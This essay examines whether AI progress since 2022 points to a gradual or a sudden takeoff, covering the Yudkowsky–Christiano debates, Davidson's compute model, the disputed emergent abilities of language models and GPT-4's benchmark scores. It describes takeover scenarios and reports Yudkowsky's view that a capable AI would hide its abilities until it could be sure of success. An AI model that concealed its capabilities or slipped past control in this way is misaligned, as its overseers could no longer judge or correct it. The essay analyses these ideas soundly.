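# What AI progress since 2022 says about gradual or sudden takeoff

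## What gradual and sudden takeoff meant before ChatGPT

In artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A timeline is a forecast of when that will happen, and two people can share a timeline while disagreeing completely about what the transition will look like. Some expect a gradual takeoff, which would take years and follow visible trends, with large effects on the world before the most powerful systems exist. Others expect a sudden one, which would last hours to months or break with earlier trends. The disagreement began well before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then AI has improved quickly and in public, and people on each side have cited the same models and charts as support. Judging those claims requires knowing what each side predicted beforehand.

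### Speed and smoothness

The words "gradual" and "sudden" each combine two properties that can vary independently. Speed is how long a takeoff lasts, and smoothness is whether it follows a trend without jumps. If an AI system doubled some measure of its ability every week, its progress would be smooth, but it would surpass humans within a few months. A takeoff could also be slow but not smooth, if a surprise discovery carried AI past human ability in a single step and a shortage of computers then held back further progress for twenty years.

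How smooth progress looks also depends on what one plots. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) imagined an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, although researchers can measure it only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark the year it rises from 5 to 15, but everything in society changes the year it goes from 66 to 200. People living through this growth would call it an explosion, even though it is a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

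The older terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff also cause confusion. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Many people who later argued for slow takeoff had a few years in mind, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. So two writers who both expect a two-year takeoff may disagree about whether to call it slow.

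### Hanson against Yudkowsky, 2008

The argument took its familiar form in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in a long series of blog posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded to work on the dangers of advanced AI, later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*.

Yudkowsky claimed that AI would at some point undergo a fast and local increase in capability, which he called FOOM. By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The resulting system would be far more intelligent than anything else around and could quickly produce advances that would take humans decades, probably including molecular nanotechnology. He expected this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that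 research better. The runaway acceleration that would follow is called an intelligence explosion.

Alexander quotes a 2013 technical report in which Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as human brains. A year of thinking would take them thirty-one seconds, and the years from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would take under twenty-one hours. If such minds could design the next generation of computer chips in less than the usual year and a half, the steady trends of the past might not continue, because human brains did all the work behind those trends.

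Hanson expected something much more like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Many people would invent and improve many technologies over decades, each building on others, and nobody could name the day it happened. In *Foom Debate, Again*, he argued that research on economic growth comes closest to describing the broad growth in capability that a FOOM involves, and that one should collect its models and data before judging any new scenario. Yudkowsky thought the conditions under which economists had gathered those data would no longer hold in a FOOM.

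Readers noticed early on that Yudkowsky's position was imprecise. Under his post *Hard Takeoff*, one commenter objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot say that a FOOM might take an hour or a day but not six months. According to another comment in the thread, a full forecast was unnecessary because a lower bound on the growth curve could be enough to show that a FOOM was coming. That is a fair answer in principle, but someone would still have to produce the bound.

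### Christiano's output-doubling test

Hanson had expected the first human-like AIs to be uploaded human brains, and his version of the gradual view lost ground as machine learning outpaced brain uploading. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), then took up the case for gradual takeoff. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he made the gradual view testable, at least in theory, by predicting that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year, and over eight years before it doubled in two.

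The word "complete" matters because any year in which output doubles lies inside some four-year stretch in which output at least doubles. The prediction would rule nothing out if the four-year doubling didn't have to finish before the one-year doubling began. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in eight years takes growth of about 9% a year, doubling in four years about 19%, and doubling in one year 100%.

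Christiano's argument starts from competition. If many people are trying to build something, and a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. Companies spend heavily to make AI more useful, so they are unlikely to leave a cheap tenfold improvement for one lucky project to find. According to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

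Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was human evolution. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, yet only humans built spacecraft. Christiano replied that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so a large potential ability sat unused until a small change released it, whereas AI companies select for useful abilities all the time. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the one relevant case. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest addition to a chimpanzee's brain produced a creature that could do nuclear engineering, so there are designs in which a modest addition greatly increases ability, and an AI project might come across one.

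Alexander concluded that the chimpanzee example deserved little weight, which seems right. But Christiano's reply shows only that jumps should be rare in crowded, well-funded fields, so the argument depends on whether powerful AI will come from such a field. Yudkowsky thought that decisive inventions tend to come from outside these fields, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did when most of the money in transport was going elsewhere. He put AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in the same class because nobody else had a team of fifteen with corporate computing power building a system like it. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo had jumped ahead by a few years' worth of progress, but he attributed this to Go having been a hobby for individual programmers until a large laboratory arrived. He did not expect general AI to be similarly neglected.

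A takeoff can count as slow under Christiano's doubling test and still be dramatic. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, taking the total from two units to four. Four years before that year began, AI output was about one eightieth of human output. Its growth from there to parity almost doubles the total, and ordinary human growth supplies the rest, so the economy passes the test by doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. Leaving human growth aside, total output grows by roughly 2%, 7%, 20%, 50% and 100% in successive years. Someone who missed the news for four years would find the economy unrecognisable.

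### What each expected to see first

In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a hostile running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, then argued with its author, Christiano, for several hours in an online chat. The transcript (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is the best record of what the two positions implied about the years before a takeoff, the only years anyone has been able to observe.

Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", until they were speeding up programming very significantly. He guessed that revenue from Codex, the code-writing model OpenAI had introduced that summer, would quickly reach something below $10 million a year and then double every year. He put worldwide spending on AI research and development at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions eventually. Soaring company valuations would fund much of that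 spending, and buyers would bid up the price of everything that goes into chips. He expected AI to pass slowly through the human range on many tasks, contrary to Yudkowsky's older chart, which puts the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. He also expected AI to speed up AI research before taking it over. The field might double its pace, double it again six months later, and double it once more three months after that.

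He also called it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year "before doom", meaning before humans lost control or died out. His prediction would be wrong, he said, if 2025 brought engineering on the scale of a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the sun, and he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. He expected shares in the chipmaker Nvidia to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI as competitors reduced its markup, though he admitted that he had lost the same bet over the previous year.

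Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, partly because regulation could keep useful AI from adding much to growth. An AI good enough to drive cars would wait years for permission, and a vaccine that takes a day to design still takes years to approve, but an AI that could end the world would not wait for approval. He also expected a sufficiently capable AI to hide its abilities until it could be sure of success, so people would not see beforehand how capable it had become. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two years and programmers everywhere adopted it.

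Yudkowsky did commit to a few predictions. When Christiano mentioned trillions of dollars in investment and revenue, Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He also agreed that 10% growth clearly due to AI would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true, though his own view did not rule it out. Neither commitment was very firm. A little over an hour after the remark about trillions, he allowed in a closing note that a trillion dollars might go into what looked like AI research, and that the system that ended the world could still be a strange prototype outside that research.

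Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted wild events at the end and nothing unusual before. Any bet between them also had a practical problem, because "you don't get to win until doom". Yudkowsky asked whether some earlier event might count in his favour. Christiano suggested that it might count if machine learning ran into obstacles on the way to human level, or if AI jumped ahead in some area that people already cared about. They stopped without agreeing on terms. Their wider exchanges eventually led to one notable bet, on AI and the mathematics olympiad.

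Someone can be sure where a process ends but unsure of the path, as a geologist can be confident that a fault will slip without forecasting the small tremors beforehand. Yudkowsky described his own position in a similar way, saying that his more confident claims were about what happens after AI has come through a turbulent period. Christiano accepted that the disagreement might have no observable consequences before the end, but said that in that case Yudkowsky should not claim credit for great predictions.

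A year before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky and Christiano already disagreed about whose view recent progress supported. Yudkowsky held that AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's picture of smooth, specialised progress, and that the years from 2015 to 2020 had gone further in his own direction than he had expected. Christiano thought that predictions based on Yudkowsky's view had been much more wrong than right over the same five years.

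### Foreshadowing, and the arithmetic of evidence

Yudkowsky warned that looking for early signs would not settle the question. After any sudden takeoff, he wrote, somebody could look over the record, "nod wisely" and find earlier systems, perhaps GPT-3, that had presaged the final one. The first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, also had a predecessor, which existed one hour earlier and could almost sustain a chain reaction. A small change was enough to make the difference, because a reaction dies away when neutrons multiply by a factor of 0.999 and grows without limit at 1.001.

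If he is right, precursors are very weak evidence for a gradual takeoff, because they would turn up after a sudden one too. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the prior odds of the two hypotheses by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

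As an example with invented numbers, suppose the gradual view gives Codex's revenue an 80% chance of growing smoothly and splits the other 20% between stagnation and a sudden leap. Yudkowsky would not be surprised by any of these outcomes, so suppose the sudden view gives each one chance in three. Someone undecided between the two views would start at 50% for each.

| What happens to Codex revenue | Chance on the gradual view | Chance on the sudden view | Likelihood ratio (gradual to sudden) | Belief in the gradual view afterwards |
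|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth growth | 80% | 33% | 2.4 | 71% |
| Stagnation | 10% | 33% | 0.3 | 23% |
| Sudden leap | 10% | 33% | 0.3 | 23% |

Each product that grows smoothly is weak evidence against a view that allows for either smooth or sudden growth. Three unrelated products that all grew smoothly would together give odds of about 14 to 1 for the gradual view.

But someone who believes in sudden takeoff need not spread the probability evenly. Christiano offered Yudkowsky a different version, in which smooth growth and rising investment all happen "and then one day the AI explodes". Someone who holds that version gives smooth growth the same 80%, so the ratio is 1, and even a hundred smooth products in a row would not favor either view. Only the explosion would distinguish this version from the gradual view, and that comes too late to be useful. A view that predicts little before the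 end is therefore hard to confirm or refute early, even if it is true.

Nobody can consistently use both versions at once. The probabilities in each column of the table have to add up to 100%, so if leaps are likelier on the sudden view, something else must be less likely on it. Someone who counts every leap as evidence for the sudden view has to count every uneventful year as slight evidence against it. Likewise, a gradualist who counts each smooth curve as evidence for gradual takeoff has to count each jump as some evidence against it. Christiano's test also has a loophole, since takeoff may simply not have started in a world economy growing at 3% a year. Writing the probabilities down beforehand would prevent most of these evasions, but hardly anyone had done so by 2021.

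### Davidson's estimate: smooth and about three years long

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on a gradual takeoff appeared in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, by Tom Davidson of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how long it would take to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could perform all of them as well as a human professional. (People often shorten this to 20% and 100% of jobs.) Davidson's median estimate was about three years. He gave roughly a 10% chance that it would take less than three months, 25% that it would take less than one year and 80% that it would take less than ten.

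In the model behind the estimate, capability rises continuously with effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a system, adjusted for improvements in the algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that the system that can do everything needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the system that can do a fifth. He expected effective compute to be growing more than fivefold a year by then, and possibly a hundredfold, because investment would surge and AI would be doing part of the research. A 10,000-fold increase takes a little under six years at fivefold annual growth and two years at hundredfold growth. In his simulations, AI's contribution to AI research shortened the takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

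So a takeoff can be continuous and still be fast. Even assuming that progress has no discontinuities, Davidson gave about a 15% chance to a takeoff of under a year. He also thought that AI would then probably go from matching professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year.

He described these probabilities as in flux and not robust. They depend heavily on his guess about how much computation it takes to train AI that matches humans at everything. When he replaced his median for that quantity with one 100,000 times smaller, the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year rose from about 25% to about 40%. His estimate is stronger evidence that smoothness and speed are independent than that takeoff would take three years.

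Davidson also drew a distinction that bears on Christiano's test, between a takeoff in capabilities (what AI could do) and a takeoff in impact (what it has actually changed). If people keep control of their AI systems, he expected the economy to take around ten years to go from using AI in 20% of tasks to more than 95%, because firms adopt new technology slowly, workers resist it and regulators are cautious. He also put the chance at about 15% that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before becoming able to disempower humanity. In that case, Yudkowsky would be largely right about the economic record, and Christiano would be right that the technology improved smoothly.

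### Three camps

By the time ChatGPT appeared, people who forecast how takeoff would go usually also had a view about what to do. Safety researchers who expect a sudden takeoff, with Yudkowsky and MIRI as the central example, think there will be little or no usable warning. In their view, somebody must solve the technical problem of controlling a superhuman AI in advance, without first practising on a slightly weaker one, because humanity may not recover from the first serious failure. Alexander points out that the one consolation in this scenario is that whoever builds the first such system could in principle do everything right without having to persuade a legislature.

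A larger group of safety researchers, including Christiano and Davidson, expects a gradual takeoff but still considers it dangerous. They expect warning signs, weaker systems to experiment on, and governments that are aware of the problem. They also expect many companies and states to compete at once, with nobody in charge. They think much of the useful work is in shaping policy as well as in laboratory research. Christiano wrote in 2018 that the whole process might take only a few years, with the world changing so quickly that people could easily fail to handle it well.

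Accelerationists want AI built faster and with few restrictions. The best-known group is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that took shape in 2022. Accelerationists tend to take "gradual" to mean manageable. If each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, they reason, people will find its faults while they are small and correct them in use, as they did with cars and electricity. They therefore welcome a smooth trend, both because it is evidence against a sudden takeoff and because it seems to remove the reason to worry.

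A smooth takeoff would be manageable only if institutions could adapt in the time available, and Christiano's camp does not assume they can. By Davidson's figures, the abilities would arrive in about three years, but the economy would need about ten to absorb them.

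## Emergent abilities, 2022–2023: whether new skills appear suddenly

In their 2021 chat, Christiano told Yudkowsky that a jump in some area people already cared about might count in favour of sudden takeoff. The following year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) reported dozens of what looked like such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They compared language models of different sizes, measuring size by either the amount of calculation used in training or the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a graph, scores stay near random guessing as models grow, then climb well above it at some size.

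Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the user shows the model a few solved examples and then asks a new question. These are some of the abilities they listed, with the size at which each appeared:

| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training calculation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
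| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Results on the Word in Context test show how badly people could misjudge what larger models would do. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained a much larger model without the changes they had proposed, and it beat chance.

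But the curves had few points. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites a typical case in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest model was more than 13 times the size of the next largest, so the results don't show how steeply accuracy rose between them.

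Wei and colleagues wrote that the size at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better data or training can lower it. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance where two models more than twice as large had failed. They also raised an objection that soon became famous, that marking answers only as right or wrong can hide steady improvement. On six tasks, they found that small models were already giving the correct answer more probability while their scores stayed flat. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where answers have no intermediate steps.

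### How all-or-nothing scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), turned that objection into a theory and tested it. A language model writes its answer in tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p* and errors are independent. An answer of *L* tokens is then entirely correct with probability *p*ᴸ. The average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises.

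For a ten-token answer, the two measures look like this:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Each of the first three steps removes one wrong token, but the first adds about 2 percentage points to the success rate and the third adds 24. The same models therefore seem to gain the skill suddenly if you plot the last column and steadily if you plot the middle one.

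Small tests make new skills seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model with a 0.6% success rate will more often than not get all 100 questions on a test wrong, and so appear to lack the ability altogether. Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual progress look sudden. If a question has two options and the probability the model gives the right one rises from 49% to 51%, its mark goes from 0 to 1.

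Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory by having four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exactly correct answers counted, scores on the longer answers jumped sharply. When they re-marked the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, scores improved smoothly. Adding test questions showed that even the smallest model did better than chance.

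They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests contributed by many researchers. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Finally, they produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. A network that steadily improved at classifying single handwritten characters seemed to acquire the skill abruptly when it got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

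The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that scoring rules created the jumps Wei and colleagues had found. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that language models might still have some emergent abilities. Berti and colleagues are more critical. They point out that an answer of 2724 to a sum whose answer is 9724 needs only one token changed, although it is wrong by 7,000. They also object that one of the smooth-looking graphs uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks unremarkable. Four models, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, are too few to establish either a smooth curve or a jump.

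### Which jumps survived

Some later studies found the same mechanism in other settings. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a test on which scores across 19 models stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation, then rose suddenly. A simple trend line through the smaller models predicted the larger models' performance on every step except the last, which was easy division. The likely cause is that errors accumulate across the steps. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang compared thousands of publicly available models on twelve standard tests and found no sharp transition on any, though some curves were wavy.

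Other jumps did not go away when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested more than thirty models on twelve tasks and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. On eight tasks, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, including MMLU and a set of school maths problems, models of every size did no better than random guessing until loss fell to about 2.2. The turning point remained when the researchers re-scored MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability that the models gave to the right answer, a measure with no threshold. After the turning point, though, scores climbed gradually.

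Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, gave an explanation that corrects both sides. Training starts from random values, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition hundreds of times at each size, then tested them on longer sums than they had seen. The runs mostly fell into two groups, those that had learned the method and those that had not, and the groups stayed distinct even under a smooth measure of error. But above a minimum size, the share of runs that succeeded rose gradually as models got larger. A graph with one run per size can therefore show a sudden jump or a straight line, depending on luck.

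Repeating this with large models would cost too much, so they reset the last layer of two existing ones and retrained each 80 times on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With the same mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups, while the larger model's runs consistently scored at the level of guessing or better. The failed runs had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. Some apparently sudden gains in knowledge on MMLU may therefore come from a model learning to reply with a letter.

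By 2026 researchers had also linked some jumps to changes inside the models. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traces sudden gains to particular attention patterns, which determine the earlier words a model draws on, and reports that larger models learn these patterns faster on average. Scoring rules therefore explain many of the jumps reported in 2022, probably including most of those in arithmetic, but not all of them.

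### How each side used the dispute

People who expected gradual progress welcomed the mirage result, and some took it further than the paper did. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer says there is no evidence that in larger models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The article suggests that the worry about unpredictable abilities can perhaps be "put to bed". *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a letter published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, cites the paper and argues that people would see dangerous behaviour coming "from far away" and have plenty of time to stop it. Accelerationists usually make this step from smooth progress to manageable risk, but the GPT-3 experiments don't support it, because they measured arithmetic and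 give no evidence about how much time people would have.

The other side replied that people care whether a whole task succeeds. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a computer attack with one faulty step fails. If a task is all-or-nothing, the jump is real for the people who care about it, however the probability of each token changes. The forum post *takes on takeoff* argues that such jumps matter for safety partly because methods for controlling AI may stop working after one, and because there may be little time between a first warning and a catastrophe. Methods that use one AI to supervise a slightly stronger one also depend on the gap between them being small.

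*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) shifted at least one person's view. In a post with the same title, a user of the forum LessWrong who had previously argued against a hard takeoff called the paper "strong evidence that language models often have surprising jumps in capabilities", though the user did not think it settled the debate.

Both sides are right about their own measure, but the smooth one helps with forecasting only if it gives some warning before the jump. In the ten-token example it does, since anyone who knew the formula and had seen token accuracy rise from 0.6 to 0.7 to 0.8 could have predicted the 35%. If researchers find a smooth measure only after the jump, Yudkowsky's warning about hindsight applies, because people can nearly always find a precursor afterwards.

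The record of forecasting is mixed. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied models' answers to a standard science test. On about 90% of questions, the probability that a model gave the correct answer, out of everything it could have written, rose reliably with training compute. When they counted only the listed options, that share fell to about 40%, because the probabilities of the wrong options also fluctuated. Switching to a smooth score did not restore predictability. This limits the solution that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who all worked on this study too, had seemed to offer in 2023, which was to use smooth scores to make progress predictable.

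Forecasters can make better predictions by giving smaller models extra training on a task. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes a method that uses the results to predict when larger models will manage the task without the extra training. The method predicted the turning point on MMLU from models trained with up to 4.3 times less compute, but only 1.9 times less on a test of common sense. If a laboratory increased training compute fivefold each year, that would give about eleven months' notice on MMLU and under five on the common-sense test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

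### What larger models can show about takeoff

These graphs plot performance against model size, but takeoff is about how fast abilities change over time. OpenAI trained the 13-billion- and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 as part of one project, so the jump between them doesn't show that speed. If a laboratory's training compute grew fivefold a year, it would take about nineteen months to cross that gap. A jump that looks vertical on these graphs could therefore be fairly slow for people living through it.

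Jumps in single skills are also compatible with smooth progress overall. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a hypothesis that models learn many separate pieces of knowledge, each all at once, and that larger models have room for more pieces. If models learn different pieces at different model sizes, the average score over hundreds of tasks rises smoothly while scores on individual tasks jump. Someone who expects a gradual takeoff should therefore expect some real jumps, and any one of them is little evidence for or against that view.

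The mirage result is also weak evidence against a sudden takeoff, because success rates on individual steps multiply in longer tasks too. Suppose a research project takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of such projects. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. Real researchers notice and repair many of their mistakes, so the actual rise would be more gradual. Still, steady gains in reliability could take AI from almost useless at independent research to good at it over a short stretch of progress.

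Neither paper addresses whether that would start an intelligence explosion. People designed and trained all the models in both papers, and GPT-3's ability to add four-digit numbers did not speed up work on its successor. Yudkowsky's prediction depends on AI speeding up AI development, and Christiano's depends on how the world economy grows before AI becomes very powerful.

One finding in the 2022 paper that doesn't depend on scoring does bear on their disagreement. Wei and colleagues listed chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out its intermediate steps, as a technique that helps only large models. On maths word problems, it started to beat ordinary prompting at around 100 billion parameters. It worked on existing models without new training, so they already had a considerable ability that went unused until someone found the right way to prompt them. Christiano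 had argued that companies would rarely leave cheap, large improvements for one lucky project to find. They had left this one, although it was in a narrow area and anyone with access to a large model could copy it as soon as it was public.

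## How each side read ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, most people outside the field saw a single leap because three things reached them almost at once: a language model that had finished training months earlier, a chat product that made it easy to use, and a rush of public attention. These changed at very different speeds, and much of the argument over whether ChatGPT showed gradual or sudden progress comes from confusing them.

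### Model, product and reception

GPT-3, the model at the centre of the dispute over emergent abilities, came out in 2020. OpenAI first announced its successor, GPT-3.5, in the release post for ChatGPT, where it wrote that the model had finished training in early 2022. AIwire (2022) reported a week later that GPT-3.5 was a series of models trained on text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. People who had last tried a language model in 2020 saw more than two years of progress at once when they tried ChatGPT.

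To make a chatbot out of GPT-3.5, OpenAI had people rank several replies to the same message. It trained a second model to predict those rankings, then adjusted the chatbot until its replies scored well. In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), John Schulman of OpenAI said that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models but not substantially different in raw ability, as measured by standard benchmarks. His colleague Jan Leike said that the same basic models had been available for almost a year through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use them in their own software.

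OpenAI's staff did not expect ChatGPT to be a hit. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that an executive told them in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot within two weeks, which confused some of them because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes article in which Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, recalled that nobody there had found the chatbot really useful. The company had shelved it that autumn and revived it only when the alternatives failed to catch on internally. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch, according to estimates in MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023).

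ChatGPT went from zero to 100 million users while the model's ability barely changed. Between 2020 and early 2022, ability had risen a good deal while the public hardly noticed. A jump in November 2022 therefore appears in the headlines but not in the benchmarks.

The speed of ChatGPT's adoption is still weak evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky had said that regulation could keep useful AI from changing much before the end, yet 100 million people started using ChatGPT without any regulator having to approve it. That counts slightly against his view, though his examples were self-driving cars and vaccines, which need a licence, while a chatbot doesn't. ChatGPT is also some evidence against Christiano's view. He had argued that competing companies seldom miss large, cheap improvements, but OpenAI and its API customers had the main ingredient for almost a year before anyone built a popular product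 with it. The improvement they missed was in usefulness rather than intelligence, but his argument was about usefulness.

### GPT-4 and the exams

GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, was a more capable model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares it with GPT-3.5 on dozens of tests, including these:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam for US lawyers (out of 400) | 213 (about 10th percentile) | 298 (about 90th) |
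| LSAT, for admission to law school | 149 (about 40th) | 163 (about 88th) |
| US biology olympiad semifinal (out of 150) | 43 (31st–33rd) | 87 (99th–100th) |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 10 school maths contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |
| MMLU multiple-choice exam | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval, writing short Python functions | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Leetcode, hard programming problems (out of 45) | 0 | 3 |

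The best-known result was the bar exam, where GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of candidates and GPT-4 in the top tenth. GPT-4's score was 40% higher than GPT-3.5's, but human scores are bunched closely enough that this moved it past about four fifths of the candidates. Yudkowsky's chart of the village idiot and Einstein relies on the same effect. If human abilities fall within a narrow range, steady progress crosses that range quickly and looks like a jump when AI is ranked against people.

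OpenAI's percentile was also too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th among those who qualified as lawyers. On the written parts, it outscored only about 15% of qualified lawyers. The table also shows that the gains were uneven, with GPT-4 doing no better on the writing test and slightly worse on the school maths contest.

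The release dates made progress look faster than it was. The public got GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT, but GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, had finished training about a year before GPT-4 came out.

At least two groups had predicted some of the gains. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (December 2022), Bommarito and Katz gave GPT-3.5 a full practice version of the bar exam's multiple-choice section. It got 50.3% right, against 25% by chance. When asked to rank the four options, it put the right answer in its top two 71% of the time and its top three 88% of the time, against 50% and 75% by chance. Ranking gives partial credit, like the smooth measures in the emergence dispute. Bommarito and Katz concluded that a language model would pass this section in the near future. They didn't name a date, but GPT-4 passed the whole exam about three months later.

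OpenAI made its own forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. Researchers measured the loss of smaller models, trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, on the company's internal code. They fitted the curve *L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*, where *C* is compute, *b* is negative and *c* is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The curve predicted GPT-4's loss accurately.

OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve HumanEval problems by extrapolating from models with at most a thousandth of its compute. It assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) shrinks as a power of compute. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute halves this quantity for some problem. If one model solves the problem 1% of the time, the next three would solve it 10%, 32% and 56% of the time. Although the formula is smooth, a programmer would find the first model useless and the last one handy.

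These forecasts were good except on the easiest group of problems, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. But they covered only problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, and they left out the 15 hardest. The method therefore works for abilities that small models already show traces of, but it has nothing to extrapolate from for emergent abilities, which small models seem to lack. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, citing a reasoning task on which models had done worse as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend. It also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so outsiders could not check whether the model lay on the curve.

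### OpenAI's case for a slow takeoff that starts soon

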